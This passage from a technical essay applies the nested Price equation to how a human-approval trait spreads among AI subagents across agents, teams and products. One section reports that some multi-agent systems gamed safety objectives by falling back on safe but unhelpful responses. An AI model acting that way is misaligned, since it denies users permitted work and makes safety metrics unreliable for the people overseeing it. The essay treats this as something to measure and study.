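Engineers often use one subagent template in several teams, which breaks the rule that every unit belongs to only one unit at the next level. The best remedy is to count each placement as a separate unit. If the same template supplies the askers in A2 and B1, it has four placements, two in each team. Each placement then has its own agent, team, product and fitness, and the terms again add up to the total change.

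The placements are not independent, because an edit to the template changes all four at once. They therefore provide less evidence than four separately written subagents would. When testing whether a result could be due to chance, the analyst should treat all the placements from one template as a cluster.

Counting each template once would avoid this problem but measure something different. If one template that asks has four placements and four templates that do not ask have one each, half of the placements ask but only a fifth of the templates do. The share of placements is closer to what customers experience.

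Sometimes two teams share the same agent at run time instead of using separate copies of one template. The analyst can then divide the agent's weight between the teams, for example in proportion to how often each calls it. This keeps the total weight correct, but sharing the agent makes the teams more alike, which tends to reduce the between-team covariance.

Subagents that all run on the same base language model may behave so similarly that selection has little variation to act on. If 15 of 16 subagents asked a human, the variance in this trait would be 0.059, compared with 0.25 if half of them asked. With the same overall slope of fitness on the trait, selection would be less than a quarter as strong.

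This situation is also common in research. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) studies a team that revises itself from experience, and all its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.6 unless otherwise stated. Using the same model makes team designs easier to compare, but any tendency that comes from the model itself will be much the same in all of them.

Using several base models restores some variation. Hu and colleagues let their system choose a model for each agent, and the share of reasoning problems it solved was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the best single-model version. But models differ in many ways at once. If engineers copied the agents with the most capable model, and those agents also happened to ask humans more often, asking would spread even if it had not helped.

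A better remedy is to keep the base model the same and vary only the instruction to ask. Engineers could add the instruction to a random half of the placements and then count each placement's descendants. This varies the trait without deliberately changing anything else, but it reveals little about tendencies that an instruction cannot alter.

### Edits by engineers

When an engineer rewrites a subagent's prompt, the resulting change in the descendant's trait belongs to the transmission term. That term also includes the effects of model updates, so a single total can hide important engineering decisions. The best remedy is to record every edit and its source, then calculate each source's part of the term separately. If engineers restored the trait to two of the seven subagents that lost it in an update, their part would be +0.125 and the update's part would remain −0.4375.

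The analyst must also decide whether an edited subagent is still a descendant of the old one. Suppose an agent has one subagent that asks and one that does not, and both ask in the next release. The proportion that ask has risen by 0.5. If an engineer added an instruction to the second subagent, both have a fitness of one, and the transmission term accounts for the whole increase. If the engineer replaced the second subagent with a copy of the first, the first has a fitness of two and the second zero, and the selection term accounts for the whole increase.

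The released product could be identical in the two cases, but version-control records can often distinguish them by showing where the new configuration came from. If an engineer wrote it from scratch, it has no parent, and the equation must include the extra term for newcomers.

Automated editing makes this harder, because a language model can combine ideas from many earlier configurations without copying any of them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes that these models make targeted changes instead of random ones. The transmission term may therefore contain most of the improvement, especially if the system generates one well-chosen revision instead of many candidates. An analyst looking only at the selection terms could wrongly conclude that the system was hardly improving.

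### Product traits that are not averages

A customer may care less about the average subagent than about whether the product asks for approval. Suppose every irreversible action in a product passes through all of its subagents. One subagent that asks is then enough to involve a human, so products A and B both score 1 on the product's own trait, although their average traits are 0.75 and 0.25. Selection among products is −0.1875 for the average trait and zero for the product's own trait. After the model update, a single remaining asker in each product would keep both scores at 1, even as the overall proportion of askers fell to 22 percent.

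The best remedy is to test each product as a whole and write a separate one-level equation for the result. The nested equation can still track the subagents' average, which indicates how much protection would remain if one asker failed.

If each irreversible action belongs to just one subagent, the analyst can instead measure the share of actions that had approval. This is an average over subagents weighted by their number of actions, so the nested equation applies to it. But because the weights depend on use, the covariances will include changes in how much work each subagent receives.

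A high score can also be a bad sign. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* reports that some multi-agent systems exploited safety objectives by falling back on safe but unhelpful responses. A product that asked for approval at every step would score perfectly here, but its users would probably get annoyed and approve everything. The analyst should therefore also record how often subagents ask for approval they don't need.

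### Too few products

A company may have thousands of subagents but only a few products, so chance can easily dominate the top term. If product A had grown quickly instead, for reasons unrelated to asking, the term would have been +0.1875 rather than −0.1875.

One way to judge the role of chance is to consider every way of matching the products' fitness values to their traits. If the trait is irrelevant and no two products tie, the probability of getting the most negative result is 1 in 2 with two products, 1 in 24 with four, and 1 in 120 with five.

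Combining results from several releases helps, but less than combining the same number of independent releases would, because the same products and customers appear each time. If customers can configure their own versions of a product, an analyst could treat each installation as a separate unit. Otherwise, the top term is best read as describing what happened to these particular products.

### Randomly reassigning agents

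Even with many teams, a company cannot tell from the release log which terms of the Price equation are cross-level by-products. Charlat and colleagues conclude that choosing the right level requires some other kind of knowledge. A company can get some of that knowledge by randomly reassigning its agents, which is much easier with software than with animals.

The four agents in each product can form two pairs in three ways. Suppose a random draw puts A1a with A2b and A1b with A2a in product A, and B1a with B2a and B1b with B2b in product B. Two hypotheses give different predictions for the next trial:

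- If team composition matters, each subagent's fitness depends on its own trait and on the averages of its team and product, following the regression formula that fitted the original data exactly.
- If success belongs to the agents, each subagent has the same number of descendants as before, wherever its agent works.

Agent A2a is the clearest case. In the original log, its subagents ask a human and have no descendants. Its new partner's subagents also ask a human, so each of A2a's subagents should now have two descendants under the first hypothesis and still have none under the second.

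| Term | Original log | If team composition matters | If success belongs to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Teams | +0.1875 | +0.094 | −0.031 |
| Agents | −0.0625 | −0.094 | +0.156 |
| Subagents | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Sum | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

Under the second hypothesis, reassignment cannot change the sum, because it only moves the same traits and fitness values into different teams. If other conditions stay the same, a change in the sum too large to be chance suggests that something about the teams affects fitness.

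The product term is the same in every column because no agent changed products. To find out whether the products themselves affect fitness, the company would have to move agents between A and B.

A third possibility is that team A1 has better tools or easier tasks, so any agents working there will do well. The company should therefore also assign pairs to the teams' places at random, and repeat the draw several times. The engineers who decide what to copy should not know where an agent worked before, since its reputation could affect their decisions.

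Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of partners affects the evolution of cooperation. In one condition, the system picked the five players of each game at random. In another, it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In the cleaning game, an agent's rank depended on how many steps it had spent cleaning in its last episode.

When 50 agents are split at random into groups of five, on average only about 18 percent of the trait variance lies between groups. Grouping by rank raises that share, which gives selection between groups more to act on. If similar agents had tended to work together, a company that randomly reassigned its agents would usually reduce the variance between teams. The company would learn more about causes from such a trial, but the trial's team term would no longer measure the strength of selection among teams in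 normal operation.

Reassignment cannot separate a trait's absolute effect on fitness from its effect on competition with teammates, the same limit that Thies and Watson identified for water striders. To separate the two effects, the company could adapt their proposed experiment: fix the number of placements each team will have in the next release, replace some of the subagents with stronger competitors and see whether the remaining subagents have fewer descendants.

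The company should reassign agents only among positions that require the same tools and skills. An agent with tools for deleting databases would be useless in a team that writes advertisements, and its failure there would not be evidence about its usual team. In a small product, this restriction may leave very few agents to exchange.
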